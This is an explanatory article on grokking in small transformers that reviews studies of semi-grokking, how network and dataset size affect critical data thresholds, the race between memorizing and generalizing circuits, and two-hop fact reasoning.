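If κ is 2 or more, the best solution gives all the weight to a single circuit, so the network should end up either memorizing or generalizing. The outcome might be the same every time, perhaps because the memorizing circuit forms first and stays dominant, or it might depend on the random seed. Either way, each run would show full grokking or none.

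If κ is below 2, the best solution contains both circuits, with equal strength if they are equally efficient. Test accuracy should be intermediate, because the generalizing circuit outweighs the memorizing circuit on only some test sums. Accuracy should also improve late, because the memorizing circuit still forms first.

Varma and colleagues did not know which case applies to a real transformer, which limits how much a positive result can prove. They could have explained an absence of semi-grokking by concluding that κ was large, whereas an absence of ungrokking would have been strong evidence against the theory.

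### Why it is hard to produce

Training near the critical size takes extremely long. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) describes the time to generalize as diverging when the training set shrinks toward a critical size. On another task, Power and colleagues measured a 40–50% increase in training time per 1% of data removed at 25–30% of the table. If that rate held from 30% down to 12%, training would take 400 to 1,500 times as long, and a network that groks after 10,000 epochs at 30% would need 4 to 15 million at 12%.

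The critical size also varies between seeds, so nobody knows in advance where it lies for a given run.

The two circuits must also be closely matched. Suppose again that the two weights add up to 9 and that the generalizing circuit's lead varies across test sums with a standard deviation of 2 logits. For an accuracy between 20% and 80%, the average lead must be between about −1.7 and 1.7 logits. This requires the circuits' norms to be within about 13% of each other with the simulation's κ of 1.2, and within about 2% with a κ of 1.8. For comparison, most purely generalizing networks have norms of 27 to 33, a range of about 10% on either side of the middle, although part of this spread comes from different strengths of weight decay.

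Varma and colleagues therefore trained many networks on datasets somewhat larger than their estimate of the typical critical size. They expected a few seeds to produce, by chance, an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one. In those runs, the two circuits could still be about equally efficient.

### Two hundred runs

The experiment used addition modulo 113, with 20 dataset sizes evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 sums (about 12% to 16% of the addition table) and ten seeds for each. Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly showed semi-grokking when training ended, including one that had reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many other runs hovered at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels in turn, before generalizing perfectly. Some never generalized at all.

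A network with 55% or 83% test accuracy must have learned something more general than its training sums and the rule that the two numbers can be swapped. The training set contains 12% to 16% of the table, so it includes the swapped version of only 12% to 16% of the test sums.

The evidence that the network holds two balanced circuits is weaker. Varma and colleagues inferred the balance mainly from test accuracy, because their method for separating the two circuits' logits works badly in semi-grokked networks. Test accuracy also didn't rise smoothly with dataset size, as it did after ungrokking. They attribute this to practical difficulties, including variation between seeds.

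Varma and colleagues reported two oddities in the run that reached 83%: several spikes in test accuracy, and a training loss that kept fluctuating within a fixed range. They later withdrew the first. In written answers to Arize AI, Shah said the spikes probably came from a bug in the plotting code. He had no specific explanation for the fluctuating loss, but suggested that noise in training might make gradient descent switch between two similarly efficient circuits.

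These networks trained without random batches of examples, so the noise would need another source, such as rounding error. In the tiny networks of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, changing the number of processor threads altered only the order in which the computer added numbers, and so how it rounded them. This changed whether the network grokked in 49 of 300 comparisons. Rounding can evidently affect whether a network groks, but this doesn't show that it can make a single network switch back and forth.

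### A pause of ten million epochs

Varma and colleagues hand-picked one run, with 1,532 training sums, to examine more closely. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% at around epoch 8 million and stayed there until around epoch 18 million, when the parameter norm suddenly dropped and test accuracy rose to 100%. Test loss rose again at around epoch 32 million, for reasons Varma and colleagues don't know. Reaching even partial generalization took 200 times as long as an entire run by Nanda and colleagues.

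Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent finds several generalizing circuits one after another, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. The first is only about as efficient as memorizing, so both contribute to the output and accuracy stalls. Eventually a better circuit forms and replaces both. They guess that with more training, many runs that ended at partial accuracy would have generalized fully, and many that never generalized would have done so at least partially.

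If they are right, at least some semi-grokking is unfinished grokking. The two circuits may be balanced during the pause, but only until the network finds a better generalizing circuit. Whether a run counts as semi-grokking would depend on when the experimenter stops it. Varma and colleagues did not show that any of their six clear cases would have stayed at partial accuracy. The ungrokking runs that settled at a middling accuracy are better evidence for a lasting mixture of the two circuits, because those networks had already learned the rule.

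The drop in norm fits the conjecture, but the later circuit need not be more efficient than the first. Suppose the simulation with κ = 1.2 has one memorizing and one generalizing circuit, with equal norms and a weight of 4.5 each. Accuracy is then 50%, given the same spread between sums as before. Adding a second generalizing circuit that is as efficient as the first and uses separate parameters gives each of the three a weight of 3, so the generalizing circuits have a combined weight of 6 against 3 for the memorizing one. Accuracy rises to about 93%, and the total norm falls by 13%. A rise in accuracy together with a fall in norm therefore suggests that the network has found an additional generalizing circuit, but not that the new circuit is more efficient.

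One could test the conjecture by tracking which frequencies the network uses. If a new trigonometric circuit causes the jump, the set of strong frequencies should change at that moment. Varma and colleagues do not report this for the run with 1,532 sums and say it needs further investigation. Varma was less tentative in the AXRP interview, where he described the network as visibly switching between generalizing circuits of different efficiency.

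Research on the frequencies makes the idea plausible but doesn't confirm it. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that circular representations at many frequencies compete until only a few survive, most likely those with the strongest initial signals and gradients. If initial strength matters that much, a network could easily settle first on a set of frequencies that isn't the most efficient.

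*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports that frequencies emerged one after another, starting with the low ones, in a network that learned addition modulo 97 under a norm penalty. With strong weight decay, the structure instead formed abruptly and was concentrated in two or three frequencies. Both patterns differ from one complete circuit replacing another after a long pause.

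Accuracy can also jump late in training without a fall in weight norm. Singh and colleagues took a network that had grokked addition with one modulus and trained it on a small dataset for a different modulus. Its accuracy on the new task jumped from about 92% to 100% at around step 28,000. They report that weight norms increased in all their experiments, so this jump did not come with the sudden drop in norm that Varma and colleagues saw.

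### Averages and single runs

A second group, Huang, Hu and colleagues, reported semi-grokking in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers of seven widths on addition modulo 113, using 2,000 to 4,000 sums in steps of 200, and averaged the final accuracy over 11 seeds for each width and dataset size. At every width, average accuracy was partial over a range of dataset sizes spanning about 1,000 sums. For the widest network, this range was 2,000 to 3,000 sums, and accuracy was nearly perfect from 3,000 on.

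Huang and colleagues put that network's critical dataset size at about 3,000, where they observed almost perfect generalization. The critical size as Varma and colleagues define it should lie within or below the range of dataset sizes that give partial accuracy.

Test accuracy averaged across seeds can't show that any single network generalized partially. If 5 of 11 networks reach 100% and the other 6 stay near zero, the average is about 45%. The average would also rise smoothly if more seeds succeeded as the dataset grew. Theorem D.4 predicts the same smooth rise for κ of 2 or more, if the winning circuit depends on the seed.

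Their single-run curve is therefore more informative. It shows that a network of the narrowest width, trained on 3,000 sums, reached several plateaus in accuracy on new sums long after it had fitted its training data. This confirms that pauses at partial accuracy occur outside the original experiment. Huang and colleagues attribute the plateaus to repeated shifts between memorizing and generalizing, whereas Varma and colleagues would attribute them to a series of generalizing circuits. Huang and colleagues judged the circuits by accuracy alone, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

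All-or-nothing outcomes also occur in other networks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, individual runs near the data threshold were either close to chance or nearly perfect, with little in between. On one task, computing *ab* + *cd* modulo 10 from four digits, 4 of 10 networks succeeded when trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible examples, and all 10 succeeded with 3,000. Averaging the 2,000-example runs would have made them look like semi-grokking. However, the runs lasted fewer than 200,000 updates, so they were too short to show a pause that begins after millions.

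Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained 50 transformers per setting on modular addition. They measured how strongly each network's internal representation was concentrated in its five main directions, which should increase when the network finds the rule. If every run either clearly found the rule or clearly failed to, the values near the threshold should fall into two groups. Instead, the values formed a single group for the two largest primes tested, 307 and 397.

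This doesn't establish semi-grokking either. The measure isn't accuracy, and some networks may have been partway through an ordinary transition when training stopped at 40,000 steps. Another statistic suggested the kind of abrupt transition that would produce two groups, and Bi and colleagues leave the question open.

Chance can also determine whether a network near an observed threshold generalizes before training stops. When Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each, the time to generalize typically varied by about 8% between seeds, but by 18% in a setting near the threshold.

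Researchers may also miss some pauses because some studies keep only runs with clean transitions. For one of its tasks, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) kept only runs whose test accuracy never fell between reaching 60% and reaching 99%, among other criteria, to exclude reversals and generalization in several stages. Only 24 of 508 runs met all the criteria. The others failed for various reasons, so this count doesn't show how common pauses are, but a study of semi-grokking would need the runs that such a filter removes.

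Varma and colleagues tested semi-grokking only on modular addition because it was hard to produce. In the AXRP interview, Varma expected it to be very hard to observe in realistic settings. Two families of circuits would have to be almost equally efficient, training would have to find both in time, and there would have to be no intermediate circuit that does the task well. Realistic tasks usually have many families of circuits that can each do part of the task.

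## Changing the size of the network

Most of the experiments so far varied the training set and kept the network's size fixed. The definition of circuit efficiency doesn't include network size, but size could change the parameter norm that memorizing or generalizing requires, which would move the critical dataset size itself. It could also change how quickly training finds each circuit, which would move only the observed threshold. A small network may also be unable to memorize its training set at any norm, which the theory doesn't account for.

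### Wider networks needed fewer examples

Huang and colleagues also compared networks of different widths in the 2024 experiments where they observed semi-grokking. A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each symbol. A network of width 32 needed about 4,000 sums to generalize almost perfectly, and one of width 64 needed about 3,000. The widths in between followed the same trend.

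They also measured how much a network can memorize by assigning random answers to all 12,769 sums and checking what share the trained network got right. Pairs such as 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 had the same answer, as with true sums. Wider networks memorized more, with little variation between seeds.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size falls as networks grow. However, they measured the observed threshold, which could fall just because larger networks generalize faster. Their training curves cover tens of thousands of epochs, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks needed millions. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 roughly triples the number of parameters, and in the networks that Song and Ye trained, tripling the parameters cut the time to generalize to about 30%. By Kataria's power law, a network needs about 1.8 times as long with 3,000 examples as with 4,000. The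 wider network would therefore generalize sooner with 3,000 examples than the narrower one with 4,000, even if both had the same critical dataset size. These fits come from other networks and tasks, and Kataria found a weaker effect of width, so the calculation shows only that speed could be enough to explain the trend.

### Four regimes and a double descent

As width increases, the threshold falls and the memorizing capacity rises, so the two curves cross. Huang and colleagues use them to divide all combinations of network size and dataset size into four regimes:

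| Regime | Size of the training set | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Above capacity | The network memorizes part of the data, then partly generalizes | Width 8, 3,000 sums |
| "Ungrokking" | Within capacity, below the threshold | It memorizes everything and never generalizes | Width 32, 2,600 sums |
| Semi-grokking | Near the threshold | It generalizes late and only partly | Width 32, 3,000 sums |
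| Grokking | Above the threshold, within capacity | It memorizes everything, then generalizes | Width 64, 3,000 sums |

The second name is misleading, because these networks never had any generalization to lose.

Progression looks a little like grokking but has a different cause. The network can't fit all its training data by memorizing, so learning the rule lowers the cross-entropy loss directly, and training accuracy rises along with test accuracy. The parameter norm rises during progression, whereas it falls during grokking. Of five seeds at width 8, only some showed progression clearly, and they did so at different speeds.

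The regimes lead to a prediction about double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and improves again as networks grow. Widening a network should take it from progression to grokking, passing through pure memorizing only if the training set is small enough. Huang and colleagues tested this with widths from 4 to 100. With 2,600 training sums, average test accuracy first rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rose again, though no network in this range generalized fully. With 3,000 sums, accuracy only dipped between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 and 5,000 it did not dip.

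They also predicted that a harder rule would bring the dip back. With (a + b)² modulo 113 and 3,000 examples, accuracy at width 24 fell to zero. They meant the new rule to make generalizing harder without affecting memorizing. But squares modulo 113 take only 57 values, so each answer carries about one bit less information, and memorizing may have become easier. Either effect would raise the critical dataset size.

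Davies and colleagues had shown a similar curve in 2023. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97, for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the point where the networks could fit their training data, and fell again. They call this model-wise grokking and propose that enlarging a network has much the same effect as training it for longer. If so, the curve shows networks at different stages of the same process, and those in the middle might have generalized with more training.

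If efficiency were the only factor, the failure of mid-sized networks to generalize would be surprising. A network that can barely memorize 2,600 sums has little freedom in setting its parameters, and the norm it needs for memorizing should rise steeply as it nears its limit. Weight decay should then favor the rule most strongly in these networks. Perhaps the rule also requires a large norm in them, since a narrow network has fewer neurons with which to cancel the unwanted by-products of the trigonometric method. Or training may just take longer to reach the rule. Huang and colleagues did not compare the norms of the two circuits, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

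### Adding a task that has no rule

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 true sums together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. The operation symbol distinguished the two tasks. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024, and the published figures are the best of three runs. The smallest network could generalize when trained on the sums alone. With the subtraction problems added, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger. Huang and colleagues compare this to emergent abilities, which are absent in small language models and present in large ones.

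In their explanation, the random answers force the network to keep memorizing, and only a network with a lot of spare capacity can also form a generalizing circuit. To support this, they split the network's feed-forward layer, which contributes heavily to both memorizing and generalizing, into separate parts for the two tasks. Generalization then appeared in much smaller networks.

The benefit of separate parts suggests that the tasks interfere, but a shortage of capacity does not explain the factor of 1,570 well. Increasing the random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 should have taken up far more of the network, but it hardly changed the size at which generalization appeared. Doshi and colleagues also found that a network with only 500 hidden neurons could learn modular addition while storing about 1,650 wrong answers. By a rough parameter count, the largest network in the experiment was about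 1,570 times the size of the smallest, so the figure may be based on very few network sizes.

### Text classifiers that needed more data

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about size in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, that larger models need more data. They define "critical data size" as the smallest number of examples with which a network fits its training set and reaches a chosen test accuracy, so it is an observed threshold.

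The experiments covered both modular addition and text, but varied the size of the network only on IMDB, a collection of movie reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. The networks had widths from 16 to 256 and were trained on 10% to 100% of about 21,000 reviews. Wider networks had a test accuracy below 80% at more of the dataset sizes, and their average accuracy across all dataset sizes was lower. Networks with more layers also needed more reviews.

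On addition modulo 113, Zhu and colleagues tested only width 128. That network generalized from 2,000 sums after about 3,500 steps, but with 1,500 sums its test accuracy stayed below 50%. Huang and colleagues found that widths 32 and 64 needed 4,000 and 3,000 sums, so this result continues the trend of wider networks needing less data, although the two groups' training settings may differ. The disagreement is therefore between the results on modular addition and those on movie reviews, and several differences could explain it.

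One is the starting point. To produce grokking on the reviews, Zhu and colleagues made all initial weights ten times larger than normal and used a weak weight decay of 0.01. They estimate the time to generalize as

t ≈ ln(w₀/w\*)/γ,

where w₀ is the initial parameter norm, w\* is the norm at which the network generalizes, and γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. With their learning rate of 0.001, γ is 0.00001 per step, so it takes about 230,000 steps just to undo the tenfold enlargement. In their main example, test accuracy jumped after about 350,000 steps. If individual weights start at the same typical size whatever the width, a network 16 times wider starts with a norm at least four times larger. By the same formula, it needs about 140,000 more steps to come down to any given norm. Unless w\* grows as well, larger networks would then be slower to generalize, and some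 of them could appear to need more data.

Memorizing capacity also plays no part in the IMDB experiment. The labels of 21,000 reviews contain about 21,000 bits, while even the narrowest network has several hundred thousand parameters for its vocabulary alone. By contrast, the smallest networks of Huang and colleagues could not memorize their training sets. Movie reviews also don't follow an exact rule. The best test accuracy in the main example was about 87%, and a larger network may overfit more. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) reports something similar for language models that have to combine facts. Models above a certain size can match the best performance but may overfit during long training.

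A larger network can be wider or deeper, and depth further complicates the effect of size. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that plain four-layer networks failed to generalize on addition modulo 97, while eight-layer networks with residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged, succeeded. A deeper network may fail because it is hard to train, regardless of how efficient its circuits are.

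The two results are thus compatible, because the thresholds were observed on different tasks and with different training settings. Neither result establishes how the critical dataset size depends on network size, but an ungrokking experiment with networks of several widths could. If test accuracy collapsed at the same dataset size for every width, the trend that Huang and colleagues found would reflect how quickly the networks generalize, not a change in the critical dataset size.

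### Timing the two processes

Song and Ye studied speed directly. They asked how large a transformer must be before it groks at all, and their first candidate was capacity, since a network that can't memorize its training set has no reason to fit it first and generalize later. To measure capacity, they trained networks on random data and counted how many bits of the answers each network stored. An answer chosen from V equally likely symbols contains log₂ V bits, and a network that gives it the probability *q* has stored

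log₂ V + log₂ q

of them. This comes to zero for a uniform guess and to log₂ V for a confident correct answer. As the dataset grows, the total levels off at the network's capacity. Across six widths, capacity rose by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

The method comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which puts the capacity of GPT-style models at 3.64 bits per parameter. Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both probably reduce how much the network stores. Their figure therefore depends on both the network and how it was trained.

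Their main task was division modulo a prime, with half of the table for training. For the modulus 113 this means 6,328 examples. The network chooses among 115 symbols, the 113 numbers and two signs, so each answer counts for 6.85 bits and the whole training set for about 43,300. At 0.785 bits per parameter, memorizing it takes about 55,000 parameters. (By the same rate, the smallest network in the mixed-task experiment of Huang and colleagues, with roughly 64,000 parameters, could store about 50,000 bits. That already exceeds the 41,000 bits in 3,000 sums and 3,000 random answers.)

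If capacity were what mattered, grokking should begin at about 55,000 parameters. Instead, somewhat larger networks generalized without any delay. They could have memorized the training set, but learning the rule was faster. Song and Ye found that the time to memorize random answers depends almost entirely on the fraction *f* of the network's capacity that the answers fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.1 · f).

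A separate fit describes the time to generalize, which falls slightly faster than in proportion to the number of parameters. For the modulus 113, the two fits give:

| Parameters | Capacity filled | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | One half | 3,100 | 240 |
| 550,000 | One tenth | 37 | 40 |

Memorizing and generalizing are both faster in a larger network, but memorizing speeds up much more. Small networks learn the general rule before they memorize the training data, and at some intermediate size the two take equally long.

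Song and Ye tested this idea on ten primes from 97 to 139. For each prime, they found the onset size, which is the smallest network size at which all ten seeds fitted the training data before generalizing. It had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the crossing size, at which the two measured times were equal. The crossing size predicted the onset size better than capacity alone did. The onset size was typically about 32% below the crossing size, so predicting it requires a correction, and that correction changed with the training settings. The two sizes are also not fully independent, because both depend on test accuracy from the same runs.

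Their definition of grokking is much looser than the usual one. At 138,000 parameters and modulus 113, all ten seeds showed a delay, but the shortest was only two epochs. In the fits, generalizing was still far ahead of memorizing at that size, so a lag that short may be an ordinary gap between training and test accuracy.

Grokking requires that training learn the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Song and Ye show that whether this happens depends on the size of the network, which fits the circuit-efficiency explanation. Their experiment can't show whether size also changes the circuits' efficiency, because it used 6,328 examples, far more than any estimate of the critical dataset size for modular addition. With that many examples, the generalizing circuit was probably the more efficient one in every network large enough to represent it.

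### A modulus too large for grokking

Song and Ye also used their fits to predict where grokking should disappear. For this they fitted the memorizing times again, on a different range of capacity fractions, and obtained

epochs to memorize ≈ 2.94 · exp(15.5 · f).

The time to memorize never falls below about three epochs, however large the network, while the predicted time to generalize keeps falling. Memorizing can therefore be faster than generalizing only in a middle range of network sizes. The number of answers to memorize grows with the square of the modulus, but the time to generalize hardly changes. The middle range therefore shrinks as the modulus increases, and according to the fits it vanishes at a modulus of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). Above that modulus, no network of any size should grok consistently.

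At moduli 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes that Song and Ye tried showed a delay in all ten seeds. But the limit of 168 did not hold exactly, since five combinations of network size and modulus still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191. Some individual runs also showed delays beyond the limit, including 31 of the 177 main runs at 197, where the delay was one to six epochs. When Song and Ye measured both times directly for primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed at every prime, although the fits predicted they would not. The experiments support the trend, but the figure of 168 is extrapolated from rough fits.

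The limit also depends on the share of the table in the training set. Half of the table contains 19,306 examples at modulus 197, three times as many as at 113. When Song and Ye reduced the share to 40%, 30% or 25%, the networks grokked consistently again, at least with five seeds. This fits Nanda and colleagues' results, in which networks trained on 60% or more of the sums did not grok.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports a matching trend at a fixed network size. As the modulus increased from 53 to 127, the average delay fell by 72% and the squared parameter norm at memorization fell from about 5,400 to 3,200. The delay closely followed the logarithm of the ratio between the norms before and after grokking. Weight decay shrinks parameters by a constant percentage per step, so the norm takes less time to fall by a smaller ratio. A parameter norm can therefore determine how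 long grokking takes, but this is separate from whether the generalizing circuit is more efficient.

### When more data slows generalization

In the experiments on modular arithmetic, more data generally meant faster generalization. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) describes a task where this stops being true. Transformers received two strings of five DNA letters and had to produce a 6 × 6 table of scores that biologists use to align such strings. A fixed rule determines each score from three neighboring ones. The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 examples. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new strings when the training set was of intermediate size, and they needed more when it was larger. The slowdown also appeared in networks of other depths and at several strengths of weight decay. On three-digit multiplication, by contrast,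 the number of updates leveled off as data increased.

Each update used 160 examples, so a pass through a large dataset took more updates than a pass through a small one. More data still led to faster generalization when training time was measured in passes.

Memorizing takes part of the extra time. In one experiment, So and colleagues attached four random bits to every table, which the network could only memorize. This took longer when there were more examples. With large datasets, the network fitted the tables before the random bits, though the bits were much shorter, so it must have been using the rule on its training data before it had finished memorizing. This overlap also explains why, with smaller datasets around the size where generalization first became possible, adding examples made the network fit its *training set* in fewer updates. Even a partly learned rule leaves less to memorize.

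A second cause is that small samples contain accidental patterns. So and colleagues demonstrated this with Rule 90, which updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, by setting a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors was 1. One neighbor's value doesn't help predict the result across all possible rows, but in a small random sample it will predict the result slightly better than chance. Training can build on this pattern before the network has learned the full rule. The advantage fades as the sample grows. When So and colleagues trained on rows with an excess of ones, which strengthens such patterns, the networks learned the rule for ordinary rows much faster at large dataset sizes. When they removed the one-neighbor patterns from the first update in a dataset of 2,000 rows, the networks took longer on average to fit it. Both changes also altered other properties of the data, so neither experiment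 completely isolates the effect of the patterns.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found similar speedups on several tasks, including modular addition, where they trained first on a small subset and then on more data. Some of their experiments used the whole dataset for every update, so each update was one pass through the data. On a sparse-parity task with 20 inputs, a network learned from 16,384 examples in about 1,500 updates but needed more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each update on the smaller dataset also took far less computation, so the total fell by about 99%.

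Liu and colleagues trace the effect to the relative growth of the layers. Chance imbalances in a small dataset make the output layer grow sooner. A larger output layer then passes stronger learning signals back to the first layer, which has to find the relevant inputs. Starting training on a small dataset gave about the same speedup with random labels as with true ones, so the benefit did not come from learning part of the rule. Adjusting the initial scale or the learning rate of individual layers largely removed the difference between small and large datasets.

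Circuit efficiency does not explain such a slowdown, since more data should only strengthen the preference for the generalizing circuit. But the theory takes the speed at which that circuit forms as given, and these experiments suggest that the speed depends on the dataset. Adding examples can increase the generalizing circuit's efficiency advantage while making the circuit harder to find through training.

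## Two-hop facts and other language-like tasks

A single rule answers every question in modular addition, but most knowledge can't be derived from a rule. A network has to store separately the facts of whom Barack married and when Michelle was born. It can still use a rule to combine them. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a mixture of single and combined facts, and the networks grokked.

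The facts came from an invented world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 randomly chosen relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-hop fact chains two of these. The question names the first entity and the two relations ("Barack, wife, born in"), and the network has to supply the last entity without being given the middle one, called the bridge. Wang and colleagues trained the network on all 40,000 single facts, but built the two-hop training facts from only 38,000 of them. They could then test the network on new chains of those 38,000 facts, and separately on chains of the 2,000 facts that had appeared in training only as single facts.

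With 7.2 two-hop facts for every single-hop fact, the network fitted its training set by about step 14,000. Until then, its accuracy on new chains of the 38,000 facts stayed at or below 9.2%, and it took about 50 times as many steps to come close to 100%. Accuracy on chains of the other 2,000 facts had not improved after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues also examined the internal states of the network, which had eight layers. They decoded these states as if they were outputs, and swapped individual states with those from a slightly different question to see whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity, and the upper layers use the bridge and the second relation to look up the second fact. The bridge could already be decoded when the network had only just fitted its training data, but its influence on the answer was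 small then and grew during grokking. So the first half of the generalizing circuit existed early but was of little use until the second half formed, much as Nanda and Lieberum had suggested for arithmetic.

### More chains or more facts

Wang and colleagues first kept the number of entities at 2,000 and added two-hop facts, which made the network generalize sooner. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new chains before it had finished fitting its training set. They then fixed the ratio of two-hop to single facts at 9 and varied the number of entities, so that both kinds of fact grew together. The gap between fitting the training set and generalizing stayed about the same.

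They concluded that the ratio of two-hop to single facts determines how fast the model generalizes, and that the amount of data matters little. They offered this as a correction to explanations based on a critical dataset size, including those of Varma and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, who derived their thresholds partly from movie reviews.

The second comparison measures time in passes through the data. A larger dataset takes proportionally more updates per pass, so the number of updates before generalization grew with the data. Only the delay relative to fitting the training set stayed constant.

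### Counting what each circuit stores

To explain the role of the ratio, Wang and colleagues count the facts that each circuit has to store. Suppose the two-hop training facts are built from *A* single facts, with φ two-hop facts for each. A memorizing circuit stores every single fact and every two-hop fact, which makes

(1 + φ)·*A*.

The generalizing circuit stores the single facts in its lower layers. It needs a second copy in the upper layers because information in a transformer moves only upward, so the second lookup can't use the first copy. With *A* single facts, the circuit therefore stores at most 2*A* facts.

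| Single facts | Ratio φ | Memorizing circuit | Generalizing circuit, at most | Memorizing ÷ generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 7.2 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 |
| 38,000 | 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 |
| 76,000 | 7.2 | 623,200 | 152,000 | 4.1 |

Both circuits must also store the 2,000 facts that never occur in chains, but this hardly affects the comparison. At a higher ratio, the memorizing circuit must store more relative to the generalizing one. Doubling everything, as in the last row, changes nothing in relative terms. If weight decay favors the circuit that stores less, the transition should come sooner at a higher ratio and should not depend on the number of entities. It should also come sooner with stronger weight decay, and Wang and colleagues found that it does.

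Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) provide independent evidence for the second copy in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They trained transformers of different sizes on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", using up to 250,000 invented people, and estimated how many bits each network had stored. The estimate depends on how the network is assumed to store the facts. With 17 relations between people, memorizing every two-hop answer separately takes about 17 times as many entries as storing each fact once. Earlier research had found that transformers can hold about 2 bits per parameter, and the estimates came closest to this figure assuming that the networks stored every fact twice. The match is loose, since they measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. They also could not find the bridge entity inside their networks.

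Johnston and colleagues also got some very small networks stuck memorizing each two-hop answer separately, although chaining the two facts would have given better answers. Training evidently doesn't always find the circuit that stores less.

### Does the ratio replace the critical dataset size?

Wang and colleagues describe the number of stored facts as a proxy for parameter norm, which they did not measure for either circuit. Storing more facts plausibly requires more norm, as it did in the networks that memorized random answers to sums. But a fact may need more or less norm in the upper layers than in the lower ones, and efficiency is a comparison of norms at equal logits, which counting facts does not control for.

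The count also can't produce a threshold by itself. The generalizing circuit needs a second copy of a fact only if that fact is the second step of some two-hop training fact, which the memorizing circuit has to store anyway. The generalizing circuit therefore never stores more than the memorizing one, however low the ratio. If memorizing is ever more efficient, it must be because of something the count leaves out, such as the parameters that do the chaining. Wang and colleagues omit these parameters because "they pale in comparison as the number of facts scales".

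That is true of large datasets, but it means size should matter in small ones. Suppose the chaining machinery uses as many resources as storing 10,000 facts. At a ratio of 7.2, memorizing would then be more efficient below about 1,600 single facts, and generalizing would be more efficient above that. Varma and colleagues call this kind of threshold a critical dataset size. A network with 38,000 single facts would be so far above it that doubling the data would make little difference. The figure of 10,000 is invented, but the experiments don't rule out a threshold of this kind.

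The two accounts differ mainly in how the data grows. Adding two-hop facts about the same entities requires a larger memorizing circuit but not a larger generalizing circuit, once the second copies are in place. Varma and colleagues had this case in mind when they argued that a generalizing circuit does not need to grow because it already answers each new example correctly. In this case, a critical ratio and a critical dataset size are the same point in different units. Adding entities also adds arbitrary new facts, which no circuit can work out, so the generalizing circuit has to grow too.

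The efficiency argument still holds after this change, because in the two-circuit model the division of logits depends on the ratio of the two norms, which stays the same if both grow by the same factor. Wang and colleagues correct the assumption that the generalizing circuit needs a fixed norm, which is true for modular addition but not for tasks that mix a rule with arbitrary facts.

This also suggests why the two kinds of task scale differently. In the world of 2,000 entities, each first fact leads to an entity with about 19 usable second facts. The ratio therefore can't exceed about 19, and a ratio of 18 means training on about 95% of all possible chains. A fixed ratio is a fixed share of the possible chains. In modular addition, the share of the table that a network needs shrinks as the prime grows, according to the theorems of Mohamadi and colleagues and of Tian. We would expect this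 shrinkage if a larger table makes memorizing much less efficient and the rule only slightly less efficient. With two-hop facts, both solutions lose efficiency at the same rate, so the required share should stay about the same.

A simpler explanation fits the speeds equally well: more training on each second lookup could speed up learning regardless of circuit efficiency. At a ratio of 18, each single fact is the second step in an average of 18 training chains, compared with 7.2 at the lower ratio. Adding entities also leaves this average unchanged. An ungrokking experiment, which would remove two-hop facts from the training data of a network that has already grokked, could distinguish between the two explanations. If circuit efficiency determines which solution the network uses, the network should return to memorizing below some ratio, and that ratio should not depend on the strength of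 weight decay. Wang and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

### Facts without a second copy

The need for two copies also explains why the network can't chain facts that it has seen only on their own. Training doesn't reward it for storing such facts in the upper layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task to test chains that combine one of these facts with an ordinary one. Late in training, their network began to use the fact seen only on its own as the first step, but it never learned to use one as the second.

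When the network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. Zhang and colleagues found that the computation from the fifth layer onward is close to a linear transformation. The upper layers therefore get no training in looking up the fact from a bridge entity. When the researchers trained the upper layers to do this directly, without using any new chains, accuracy on the failed chains rose substantially.

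Another remedy is to make the upper and lower layers share their parameters, so that both steps can use the same copy of a fact. Wang and colleagues tried this at a ratio of 12.6. Their network learned to chain facts it had seen only singly, though much later than it learned to chain ordinary ones. By the storage count, sharing reduces the number of facts the generalizing circuit must store from 76,000 to 38,000.

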